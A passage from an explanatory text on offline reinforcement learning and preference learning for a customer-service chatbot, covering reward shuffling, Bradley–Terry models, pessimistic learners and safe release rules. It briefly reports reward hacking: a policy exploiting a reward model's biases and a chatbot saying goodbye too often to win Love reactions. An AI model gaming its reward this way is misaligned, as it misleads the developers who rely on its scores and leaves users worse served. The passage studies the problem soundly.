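where $\tilde r$ is the reward it receives, right or wrong. If $\tilde r$ is zero everywhere, only the constraint remains. Recordings of the hopping robot stop when it falls, so a policy can stay within familiar situations for long only by staying upright, which is most of the task. Plain imitation doesn't look ahead in this way, and may copy an action that soon leads to a fall.

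The effect disappears when staying within the data does not lead to success. In the records of a running robot that never falls, every attempt has the same length, and learning from wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. It also did worse than learning from true rewards on records from a mixture of good and bad policies, which offer many ways of staying within the data. More varied records therefore improve the best policy a learner could find but make the learner depend more on accurate rewards. With wrong rewards, CQL failed almost completely on a walking robot, while IQL was more robust.

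Unlike the robot's falls, an early end to a conversation isn't a clear sign of failure, since the customer may have got a quick solution or given up. But a similar bias is likely wherever skilled staff wrote the recorded replies, because any policy that stays close to those replies will sound competent regardless of the ratings. The bias can also be harmful when, for example, the log contains only evasive answers to complaints about refunds, because a pessimistic learner will then stay evasive even with perfect ratings.

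Li and colleagues recommend training every offline method on wrong rewards as well as the true ones. For human-rated conversations, a natural way to do this is to shuffle the ratings among the conversations, which preserves the overall mix of ratings but breaks their connection to what the bot did. The developer then repeats the training with the same algorithm and settings. Suppose the shop's old bot averages a rating of 3.3, the new one trained on the true ratings averages 4.0, and one trained on shuffled ratings averages 3.9. The true ratings then contributed only about 0.1 of the 0.7-point gain, so the shop could have got most of it without asking customers for ratings.

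The eBay translation experiment used a control of this kind, randomising the stars, which showed that the ratings had contributed nothing measurable. Snell and colleagues ran a related check by scoring each bot on rewards it had not trained for. With the yes/no penalty, ILQL scored −5.57 when trained with that penalty and −11.12 when trained on the original score, so the reward clearly mattered there. Jaques and colleagues found that all their bots trained on implicit signals became more cheerful and supportive, and presumed that cheerfulness had earned rewards in the batch. They did not train a bot on shuffled rewards, which could have shown whether the cheerfulness came from the rewards or from the training procedure.

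A single shuffle of the ratings can match good conversations with high ratings by chance, so a developer should repeat the shuffle several times and compare the resulting policies offline before showing any to customers. Live tests need only one or two of these policies and need not include a bot trained on reversed ratings.

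## Learning from comparisons between recorded trajectories

Most of the shop's old conversations have no rating, and it is too late to ask the customers. Staff can still read two transcripts and say which one the bot handled better. They could also score each transcript, and Kreutzer and colleagues found scores about as reliable as comparisons for translations. But comparisons don't require staff to agree on what three stars means, and they are a common form of human feedback for language models.

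### From choices to rewards

The usual way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each trajectory $\tau$ has a reward $r(\tau)$, and that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_0$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_0) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Two trajectories with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward trajectory to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Developers fit the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. If 20 staff members compare a transcript containing reply B with one containing reply A, and 16 prefer B, the best fit puts B ahead by $\log(16/4) \approx 1.39$. If all 20 preferred B, a larger lead would always fit better, so developers limit the range of rewards.

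In practice a neural network estimates a reward for each step and adds the rewards up over the trajectory. After training on the compared pairs, it can label every transition in the batch with a reward, including those in trajectories that nobody compared. An offline algorithm such as CQL or IQL then learns a policy from the labelled batch.

DPO combines the two stages into one for language models. It replaces the reward of a response with $\beta \ell$, where $\ell$ is again the log ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the prior model. It then trains the policy to maximise $\log \sigma\big(\beta[\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)]\big)$, where $y^+$ is the response the person preferred and $y^-$ is the other.

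### Why the learner needs a reference policy

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 0 and 1.39 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 3 and 4.39, so no number of comparisons can show whether both trajectories are good or both are bad. This is harmless when a learner maximises the fitted reward, because adding a constant to every trajectory's reward doesn't change which policy is best. But a pessimistic learner scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, and if rewards have no lower limit, that value is minus infinity for every policy.

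Setting a lower limit of 0 is not enough. Suppose the old bot usually apologised, but sometimes sent a link to a help page or a curt refusal. Many comparisons show that the link beats the refusal by 2. Only a few comparisons involve the apology, so its lead over the refusal could be anywhere between 1 and 4. The lowest possible reward is then 2 for the link and 1 for the apology, so a pessimistic learner switches to the link, which could be up to 2 worse than what the bot was already doing.

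*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by subtracting the value of a reference policy. If the reference policy is to apologise, the apology always scores 0, while the link scores between −2 and 1. The link's worst case is now below the apology's, so the learner keeps apologising until it has better evidence.

### Pessimism over a set of reward functions

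Their algorithm first finds the reward function that fits the choices best. It then keeps a confidence set $\mathcal{R}$ of all reward functions that fit almost as well, meaning that their log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best. Finally it selects the policy with the best worst case relative to the reference trajectories $\mu$:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)] \Big)$$

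When 16 of 20 people prefer B and the margin is 2, the rewards in the set put B ahead of A by about 0.4 to 2.7. Reply C appears in no comparison, so if rewards must lie between 0 and 5, its reward could be anywhere from 4.6 below A's to 5 above it. Relative to A, the worst cases are 0 for A, 0.4 for B and −4.6 for C, so the learner sends B, which has the highest worst case.

The reference policy scores 0 under every reward function, so the selected policy's worst-case score is at least 0. If the true reward function is in the set, the selected policy is at least as good as the reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the recorded trajectories as the reference, so that the selected policy is no worse than the policy that generated them.

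Their main theorem compares the result with any other target policy $\pi^\dagger$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{c\, C^2 \kappa^2 \log(M/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $M$ measures how many different reward functions the model can represent, and $c$ is a constant. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. A value of 3 means that a reward function with a typical error of 0.1 on recorded pairs can be wrong by up to 0.3 about the target policy's lead over the reference. If $C$ doubles, the same guarantee requires four times as many comparisons.

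The guarantee needs only partial coverage, meaning that the batch must cover one good policy, the target, rather than every policy the learner might consider. A learner that trusts its best estimate also needs data on bad policies, since it might overrate one of them. A pessimistic learner assigns a low worst-case value to poorly covered policies. If the batch covers the target well, the target's worst-case value is close to its true value, and the learner selects a policy whose worst-case value is at least as high. The shop may still fail to choose reply C, which could be the best of the three.

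The constant $\kappa$ reflects how little information a lopsided comparison gives about the size of the difference in reward. When nearly everybody prefers one trajectory, it is hard to tell from their choices whether its reward is higher by 4 or by 5. For the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 5 if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. The bound is therefore much more useful for understanding what affects learning than for planning how many comparisons to collect.

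Coverage is also harder to achieve than with a reward at every step. Zhan and colleagues prove that when people compare whole trajectories, the batch must in the worst case cover whole trajectories, not just each situation and action separately, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. This brings back the curse of horizon. Coverage can be much better if the reward depends on only a few features of a conversation, because the batch then has to cover only those.

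Raters could instead compare single actions, and step-by-step coverage would then be enough under some further conditions. But the theory for this case assumes that raters judge each reply by how well the conversation would go if the bot behaved perfectly afterwards. Staff would find that difficult when comparing two opening questions.

The worst-case step is generally too hard to compute exactly, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty. The theorem above assumes that developers know how users respond. If they have to learn this from the records, the bound gains a second error term.

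### Choosing which pairs to show raters

A thousand transcripts form almost 500,000 pairs, and labeling most of them would improve the reward model little. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, train several reward models on the comparisons collected so far, then request a label for the recorded pair on which the models disagree most. They measure disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that rank one trajectory above the other. With seven models, a four-to-three split scores 0.24 and full agreement scores 0.

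Like Li and colleagues, they found that a policy trained with uninformative rewards can do well on some benchmark tasks, so they focused on tasks where such policies did much worse.

In a simple maze, choosing pairs by disagreement achieved 93.5% of the performance possible with the true reward after 10 to 15 comparisons, compared with 78.2% for randomly chosen pairs. A program judged the pairs using the true reward, so the judgments contained no human error. In the paper's results, random choice did better than choosing by disagreement on one of the five selected tasks, traffic merging (110.1% against 89.0%). This contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that choosing by disagreement did better on all five.

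In a pilot, six people also each answered 100 randomly chosen comparisons, and the algorithm then selected from these. In a harder maze, the resulting policy scored 122.6, close to the 134.6 achieved with the true reward. All six people taught the agent to circle an open maze counter-clockwise, although the recorded trajectories were only trips between random points. The offline algorithm built the circle from pieces of those trips.

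In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) show raters simulated trajectories instead of recorded ones. They learn a model of the environment from the batch and find the best policy under each plausible reward function. They run these policies in the model and ask raters to compare the two resulting trajectories whose ranking is most uncertain. The policies avoid situations where the environment model is unreliable, so raters don't spend time judging those situations.

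The table shows how many comparisons each approach needed to score within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 0–100 scale. The last column gives results for an algorithm that could also act in the real environment.

| Task | Recorded pairs chosen by disagreement | Simulated pairs | Pairs from live interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
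| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The researchers used simulated sepsis patients and reported no comparisons by clinicians in these experiments. In a hospital, the method would let experts compare simulated patients without seeing confidential records. But if the model is wrong about how patients respond to a drug, a clinician may correctly prefer a trajectory that no real patient would follow. In the researchers' tests, a poor environment model greatly increased the number of comparisons needed.

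Disagreement about rewards can also waste questions on bad behaviour. If the reward models disagree about two rude replies, staff could settle which is worse, but no good bot would send either. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, therefore compare estimates of long-run value. They train a value function $V_i$ for each reward model and choose the recorded pair that maximises

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

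Suppose one value function gives two transcripts 4 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 2. Although the functions disagree about both transcripts, the formula gives 0 because they agree on the difference, so a comparison would not distinguish between the functions. If the second function gave 2 and 3 instead, the formula would give 2. After collecting the comparisons, Yang and colleagues also use a smaller discount factor where value estimates vary most, which limits the effect of uncertain long-run values on the policy.

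With ten comparisons per task, their method averaged 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 57.0 for the strongest alternative and 30.4 for the method of Shin and colleagues. A program made the choice in each comparison. With the same discounting, the new rule for selecting pairs scored 78.5 on a task called sweep, while selecting them by disagreement scored 18.2 and selecting them at random scored 28.7, so the gain on that task came from selecting better pairs to compare.

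The comparisons mattered much less on some other tasks. On a pushing task, training with all rewards set to zero scored 57.5, while training with ten comparisons scored 59.1. In a separate test on five Atari games, 15 people each made 50 comparisons per game. The method had the best score in every game, for example 256.7 in Breakout compared with 153.7 for the next best. A shop would probably need more comparisons than these robot tasks did, because a good conversation is harder to define than reaching a goal.

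### Correcting a preference model with the recorded choices

All of these methods assume that one reward function explains people's choices. This assumption fails if customers prefer a quick bot to a thorough one, a thorough one to a chatty one, and a chatty one to a quick one, because no three reward values can produce this cycle. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids the assumption by estimating how often people would prefer a new policy's response to the reference policy's. Its estimator combines a preference model $\hat g$, which predicts the winner of a pair, with importance weights $w$ relative to the reference policy.

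For a prompt $x$ with recorded responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $Z$ be 1 if the person preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over all recorded pairs of

$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big] + \frac12\big(w(y_1) - w(y_2)\big)\big(Z - \hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big)$$

The first part is the model's prediction for the new policy. The second part corrects that prediction using the model's errors on the recorded pairs, as in doubly robust estimation from ratings.

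Suppose the reference policy sends A and B equally often, the new policy always sends B, and people prefer B to A 80% of the time. The new policy's B is compared with A half the time and with another B half the time. If ties count as one half, people prefer the new policy in $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 65\%$ of comparisons. A model that predicts people prefer B to A only 60% of the time would give an estimate of 55%. B's weight is 2 and A's is 0, and the correction adds the missing 10 points on average. If the developer also wrongly believes that the reference policy sends B 60% of the time, the corrected estimate is 63.3%, which is still much closer to 65% than the estimate from the model alone (55%) or weighting alone (54.2%).

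In training, the policy maximises this estimate minus a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues prove a performance bound in which the errors in the preference model and the reference policy appear only as a product, whereas in their bounds for standard methods, one of the errors appears on its own. The proof requires bounded importance weights, so responses that the reference policy never gives remain as much of a problem as before.

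To check the estimator, they had a language model write pairs of film reviews and a sentiment classifier choose the more positive review in each pair. The estimate became accurate with more data when either of the estimator's two components was correct, but hardly improved beyond 800 pairs when both were wrong. They then trained models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used GPT-4o to judge the models' outputs. Their method won 72.5%, 65.0% and 63.5% of comparisons against three versions of DPO designed for noisy labels. In a test on dialogue, the version of their method with a Bradley–Terry preference model did only about as well as plain DPO. In practice they also clip large weights, which brings back some bias.

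### Is a fixed set enough for language models?

In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) doubt that any fixed set of comparisons can cover a good language model's responses. They cite earlier training runs in which the new policy's probability of a response was on average more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times the starting model's. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned models from the same family, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B. They conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic use.

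These numbers make a worst-case guarantee useless for long responses. But they apply to exact texts, so learning from a fixed set may still work if people's preferences depend on a few features, such as politeness and a correct delivery date.

DPO has a more specific weakness, which it shares with DRO: training can shift half of all replies from A and B to the unrated C without changing the loss. Increasing $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, because the loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of A and B. New comparisons would expose the problem once the bot started sending C. An explicit KL penalty like the one Xu and colleagues use would limit the shift without new human judgments, because it covers every reply the policy might send. However, it also discourages good but unusual replies.

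Some studies have measured the benefit of fresh comparisons, but much of the evidence comes from simulations. In the sepsis study, live interaction cut the number of comparisons from 225 to 75, partly because the algorithm also learned more about how patients respond. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) studies fixed comparisons from users with different tastes. Its method pools the data of similar users, then asks one user about whatever the records cover least. For example, a shop's records might contain many comparisons about politeness and almost none about speed, so the method would ask about speed. If preferences depend on $d$ features, one well-chosen comparison can be worth up to $d$ recorded ones. In simulations that began with 20% of the data and added 500 rounds of comparisons, targeted questions did 57.5%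 better than random ones. For language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that new comparisons help more than reusing old ones, though they used a large reward model in place of people.

Supporters of fixed sets argue that they cost less. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents with DPO instead of online reinforcement learning because each attempt at a research task is long and expensive. A fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering. DPO then improved the same model that had produced the pairs, so they covered its behaviour much better than a shop's old logs would cover the behaviour of a redesigned bot.

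Online training can also do worse than offline training. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compares the two directly and reports that offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain. Online DPO did worse when a separate reward model scored the new responses. The paper attributes this to the policy continually adapting to the reward model's current scores and learning to exploit its biases, whereas offline DPO uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed set.

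This result is consistent with the case for fresh human comparisons, because the online version had new responses but no new human judgments. Scoring more and more unusual responses with the same reward model adds no evidence about what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the same danger when they optimised against a fixed reward model. A developer who can't afford new human judgments may therefore do better with a fixed set of comparisons than with online training against an old reward model.

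According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), online preference training can reveal ranking errors that don't show up in a fixed set of comparisons, but it can only correct what the model produces. If the shop's bot never writes reply C, nobody will compare it with other replies until staff write it themselves. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes starting from a large offline set of comparisons and refining the result with a smaller number of online ratings.

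The shop can get new comparisons of single replies without involving customers. It can run the new bot on stored customer messages, add reply C by hand, and ask staff which replies are better. This doesn't work for whole conversations, because each later customer message in the log responds to the old bot.

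## Moving from the recorded batch to the first real users

Staff can check the new bot's replies to stored messages before any customer talks to it. Somebody must then decide whether the offline evidence is good enough to release the bot. An estimated rating above the old bot's average isn't sufficient, because the estimate may be too high.

### Release only above a lower bound

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns this decision into a rule. The developer chooses a baseline, usually the old policy's average return, and an acceptable risk $\delta$, such as 5%. The algorithm learns a candidate policy and calculates a lower bound that the candidate's true value will exceed with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the bound reaches the baseline, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays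 in use.

The simplest lower bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $b$ as the largest possible importance weight,

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J_{\text{IS}} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 conversations with one reply each, weights up to 4 and 95% confidence, the margin is $4 \times 0.0122 \approx 0.05$, or about 0.2 stars. The policy that sends B to 80% of customers has a value of 4.2 stars, so its lower bound will be about 4.0. This is above the old bot's average of 3.3, so the new policy passes the rule.

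With ten replies per conversation, the largest weight is $4^{10}$, about a million, and the margin is more than 12,000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bringing the margin back to 0.05 would take almost 700 trillion conversations. The shop could instead limit the new bot so that no reply is more than 1.1 times as likely as it was with the old one. The margin would then be 0.03, but such a small change may not improve ratings by 0.03.

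The bound from Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible weighted return, even if no return that large ever occurs. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by the same three researchers, gets a tighter bound by clipping large weighted returns. Clipping would bias an ordinary estimate, but it can only reduce the average, so a lower bound remains valid. In 100,000 simulated runs of Mountain Car, the largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed was 316. The average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, and the new method gave 0.154.

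Here, replies absent from the log add nothing to the importance sampling estimate, so the rule may reject a good bot that uses reply C, but the missing ratings can't make a bad bot look better.

Even the tighter bound needs a lot of data. The test used a simulator built from the records of a large company's website, where a policy chose between two kinds of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The new policy raised the chance of a click from 0.38% to 0.43% per advertisement, and confirming an improvement with 95% confidence took 2 million trajectories. The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. A shop's bot has far fewer visitors and many more than two possible replies.

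Developers need less data if they assume that the average weighted return follows a bell curve, or if they estimate its spread by repeated resampling. Thomas and colleagues call these versions "semi-safe" because their assumptions may be false. On Mountain Car, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, well below the 5% allowed. A riskier shortcut is to lower the confidence level. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compared its own method with the rule, and set the rule's $\delta$ as high as 0.9 and 1, or 10% and 0% confidence.

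### Choosing which policy to test

Every offline method has settings, such as the strength of the KL penalty or the number of candidate replies in BCQ, and each choice produces a different policy. A low training loss doesn't show which policy users will rate highest, so the developer has to estimate each policy's average rating from the old bot's records. Choosing the settings is therefore also an off-policy problem. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, suggest that this evaluation may be harder than learning. Learning only requires finding a direction in which the policy improves, while evaluation requires estimating the value of a policy that has moved in any direction.

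As with the 100 unrated replies, the highest estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose the shop trains 20 bots that customers would all rate 3.5 on average, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate will average about 3.87. If none of the bots beats the baseline and the shop tests each one separately at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

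Thomas and colleagues avoid this by using one-fifth of the records to find a single candidate and the other four-fifths to test it once. For the shop's single-reply conversations, testing on 8,000 records instead of 10,000 raises the margin only from 0.049 to 0.055. But if the candidate fails, the shop can't try the runner-up on the same records and keep the guarantee.

With few records, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on them but then fails the test, so the researchers also tried searching only among mixtures of the old policy and a new one. In an equal mixture, an action with a probability of 0.4 under the old policy must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Under the strict bound, this restriction cut the number of Mountain Car runs needed for an improvement from 900 to 400.

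Another way to limit the inflation is to compare only a few policies, chosen in advance. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) does this with data from past A/B tests, which randomly assigned what each user saw. The comparison is meant to help decide whether any adaptive policy is worth deploying and, if so, which ones to try. The results suggest that learning a new policy offline would have added little in the cases covered, but the paper leaves open whether this holds with more possible actions.

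Separate test records don't help much if the scoring model shares the learner's mistakes. Matveev and colleagues trained a model of listeners' feedback and used it both to choose among simulated sequences of songs and to score the chosen songs. The scores rose with the number of simulations, but the researchers acknowledge that the increase is not independent evidence of better recommendations.

### Checks before release

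When the bound is too loose to help, developers use checks that have no guarantee. Experts can screen the policy, as clinicians did for the brain-stimulation patients. For a chatbot, staff can run the new version on stored messages and read its replies without sending them, starting with those that differ most from the old bot's. Jin and Syrgkanis require the stored input to include everything that affects the output, such as retrieved documents and tool results. If the shop stores a customer's message but not the parcel's status at the time, the new bot may look up the current status and report a delivery that happened after the customer wrote.

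A reward model can score more replies than staff can read. Han and colleagues used one to score each version of Meta's chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts, and they propose blocking any version whose predicted rate of Love reactions falls. They would combine this with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The check on Love reactions is least reliable where it is most needed, for versions trained on the reward model's scores, because such a version could pass by saying goodbye too often.

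Developers can also restrict what the new policy may do. SPIBB, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, keeps the old policy's probability for any action with too few records and gives the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions. Suppose the old bot sent A to 78% of customers, B to 20% and a voucher to 2%, and only 15 people rated the voucher. If the minimum is 100 ratings, the new bot will send the voucher to 2% and B, which has better ratings than A, to 98%, however good the 15 voucher ratings were. According to *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), such methods aim to keep any loss relative to the old policy within a permitted amount with high probability. To use SPIBB on whole conversations, the developer has to group similar histories first, or no reply would reach the minimum.

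A cruder limit is on the total number of times the new policy takes an action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Horizon, a Facebook system that learned from logs when to send notifications. A controller adjusted the threshold for sending so that the new policy sent about as many notifications as the system it replaced. A shop could limit refunds in the same way.

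### A small trial that grows

None of these checks measures how customers react, so the next step is a small randomised trial. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance released policies that set the bonus offered to people for watching an advertisement. Each policy started with 0.1% of traffic, then received 5% and, if the monitored measures stayed normal, 10%. ByteDance expanded a policy beyond 10% only if it improved profit significantly without raising the cost of bonuses or harming long-term measures of use.

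If the shop's bot holds 100,000 conversations a month, 0.1% of traffic is 100 conversations. That is enough to notice a drop of half a star, but a serious failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing. At 5% of traffic, the chance of seeing it within a month is over 99%, and about five customers will experience it, compared with about 100 in an immediate full release.

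The trial also has to track the right measures. In one of ByteDance's tests, people watched 24% more advertisements with the new policy, but profit fell by 6.6%. *SAGE* (2026) reports that a measure of poor search results at a job-search service rose by 40% in a week. The ratio of dismissed jobs to applications, the closest measure based on users' behaviour, hardly changed. A shop that monitors only star ratings could miss a similar fault, so staff should also check a sample of conversations against the order records.

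The developer needs a copy of the old policy to switch back to if something goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues lost the file containing one earlier policy and had to train an imitation from its records. Switching back stops the new bot from promising more refunds, but the shop still has to deal with the promises it has already made.

### Learning from the new bot's records

After release, the shop can train the next version on the new bot's own records, as in the "batch online" cycle. Thomas and colleagues' Daedalus algorithm automates such a cycle. It serves users with the best policy approved so far, collects a batch, and tests a new candidate. The cycle improves coverage where the shop needs it, because customers now rate the replies that the new bot prefers. With 200 Mountain Car runs in total, learning from a single batch achieved a return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while learning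 from repeated smaller batches achieved between 0.7 and 0.86.

The risk of a bad release grows with each test in the cycle. With $k$ tests at level $\delta$, the chance of approving at least one bad policy can reach $k\delta$, or 50% for ten tests at 5%. The original paper gave the limit as $2\delta$, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. Keeping the total risk at 5% over ten tests requires a $\delta$ of 0.5% for each, which makes Hoeffding's margin only about a third wider.

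Horizon's first policy learned entirely from the old system's log, and initially did about as well as that system in a live comparison. It pulled ahead as daily retraining replaced the old records with its own. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar change in a video recommender. Before full deployment, its developers had too little real feedback on the model's own recommendations, so they had to rely on a reward model. In a later live test, training with the reward model raised watch time by 0.54%, and training on users' reactions raised it by 0.61%. Combining the two raised it by only 0.12%, so adding the reward model to real reactions did not help watch time.

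Repeated batches correct overestimates, because the bot sends the replies the shop overrates and collects new ratings for them. Underestimates can persist, because the bot stops sending those replies and gets no new ratings. Suppose the first two customers to receive B had rated it 1 and 3, although it is worth 4.5. B's average would be 2, below A's 3, and a bot that always sends the reply with the higher average would never send B again.

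Horizon kept making some random choices after deployment, which prevents this. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) proposes deploying several different policies that have all passed the safety test. Their interactions with users then produce varied data without exposing anyone to a policy that failed the test.

More records can't correct a faulty reward. If Meta trained its next reward model on the log of the chatbot that said goodbye too often, it would have many more examples of goodbyes that received hearts. Users who disliked the change might also leave, which could raise the average rating without any improvement in the replies. To help detect this, the shop could keep a small random group of customers on an older, fixed bot and compare how many people in each group come back.

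### Offline estimates and live results

Matveev and colleagues' study of music recommendations shows how much offline estimates can disagree. Using a public dataset of five billion interactions, they trained a policy to maximise likes and listening over a whole session. They compared it with two simpler policies, one trained to predict the next song and the other to predict the next song that a listener would like or finish. All three estimation methods ranked the session policy first. But its estimated return was 1.47 with importance sampling, 0.54 with the direct method and 0.63 with doubly robust estimation, while the old recommender's actual return was 0.59. Replacing the old recommender would more than double the return by the importance sampling estimate, but reduce it by the direct method's. The researchers ran no live test, and say that offline evaluation can't fully replace one.

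Zhao and colleagues ran four live tests, with more than 10 million devices in each group. They later checked whether a scoring model would have predicted the results using records made before each launch. The first policy in service was a model of how each bonus affects a user's immediate response. TD3+BC is an offline algorithm that combines Q-values with a penalty for departing from logged actions. The world model predicts users' responses to bonuses. The table shows the change in profit per user when the candidate replaced the policy in service.

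| Candidate | Policy in service | Offline estimate | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Immediate-response model | +9.0% | +7.7% |
| IQL | TD3+BC | −2.4% | −0.9% (not significant) |
| IQL with world model | TD3+BC | +8.2% | +8.0% |
| IQL | IQL with world model | −8.6% | −6.6% |

The last test went back to a simpler algorithm to check that the world model was responsible for the earlier gain. The offline estimates had the right sign every time and were within about 2 percentage points of the live results. The first comparison is slightly weaker than the others, because it uses the imitation of the lost policy. Fitted Q-evaluation was less accurate in the third test, with an estimate of +3.6%.

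These conditions were much easier than a chatbot's. The action was a single number, and the log included bonuses deliberately varied by up to 50%. When the researchers trained the scorer only on bonuses within 20% of the usual amount and tested it on the rest, its average error in predicting revenue rose from 30% to 99%. The scorer's predictions also depend on the number of offers staying the same under a new policy, but it rose by 22% in the last live test. The reward was the company's profit, so the close agreement doesn't show that the same scorer could predict how people would rate a conversation.
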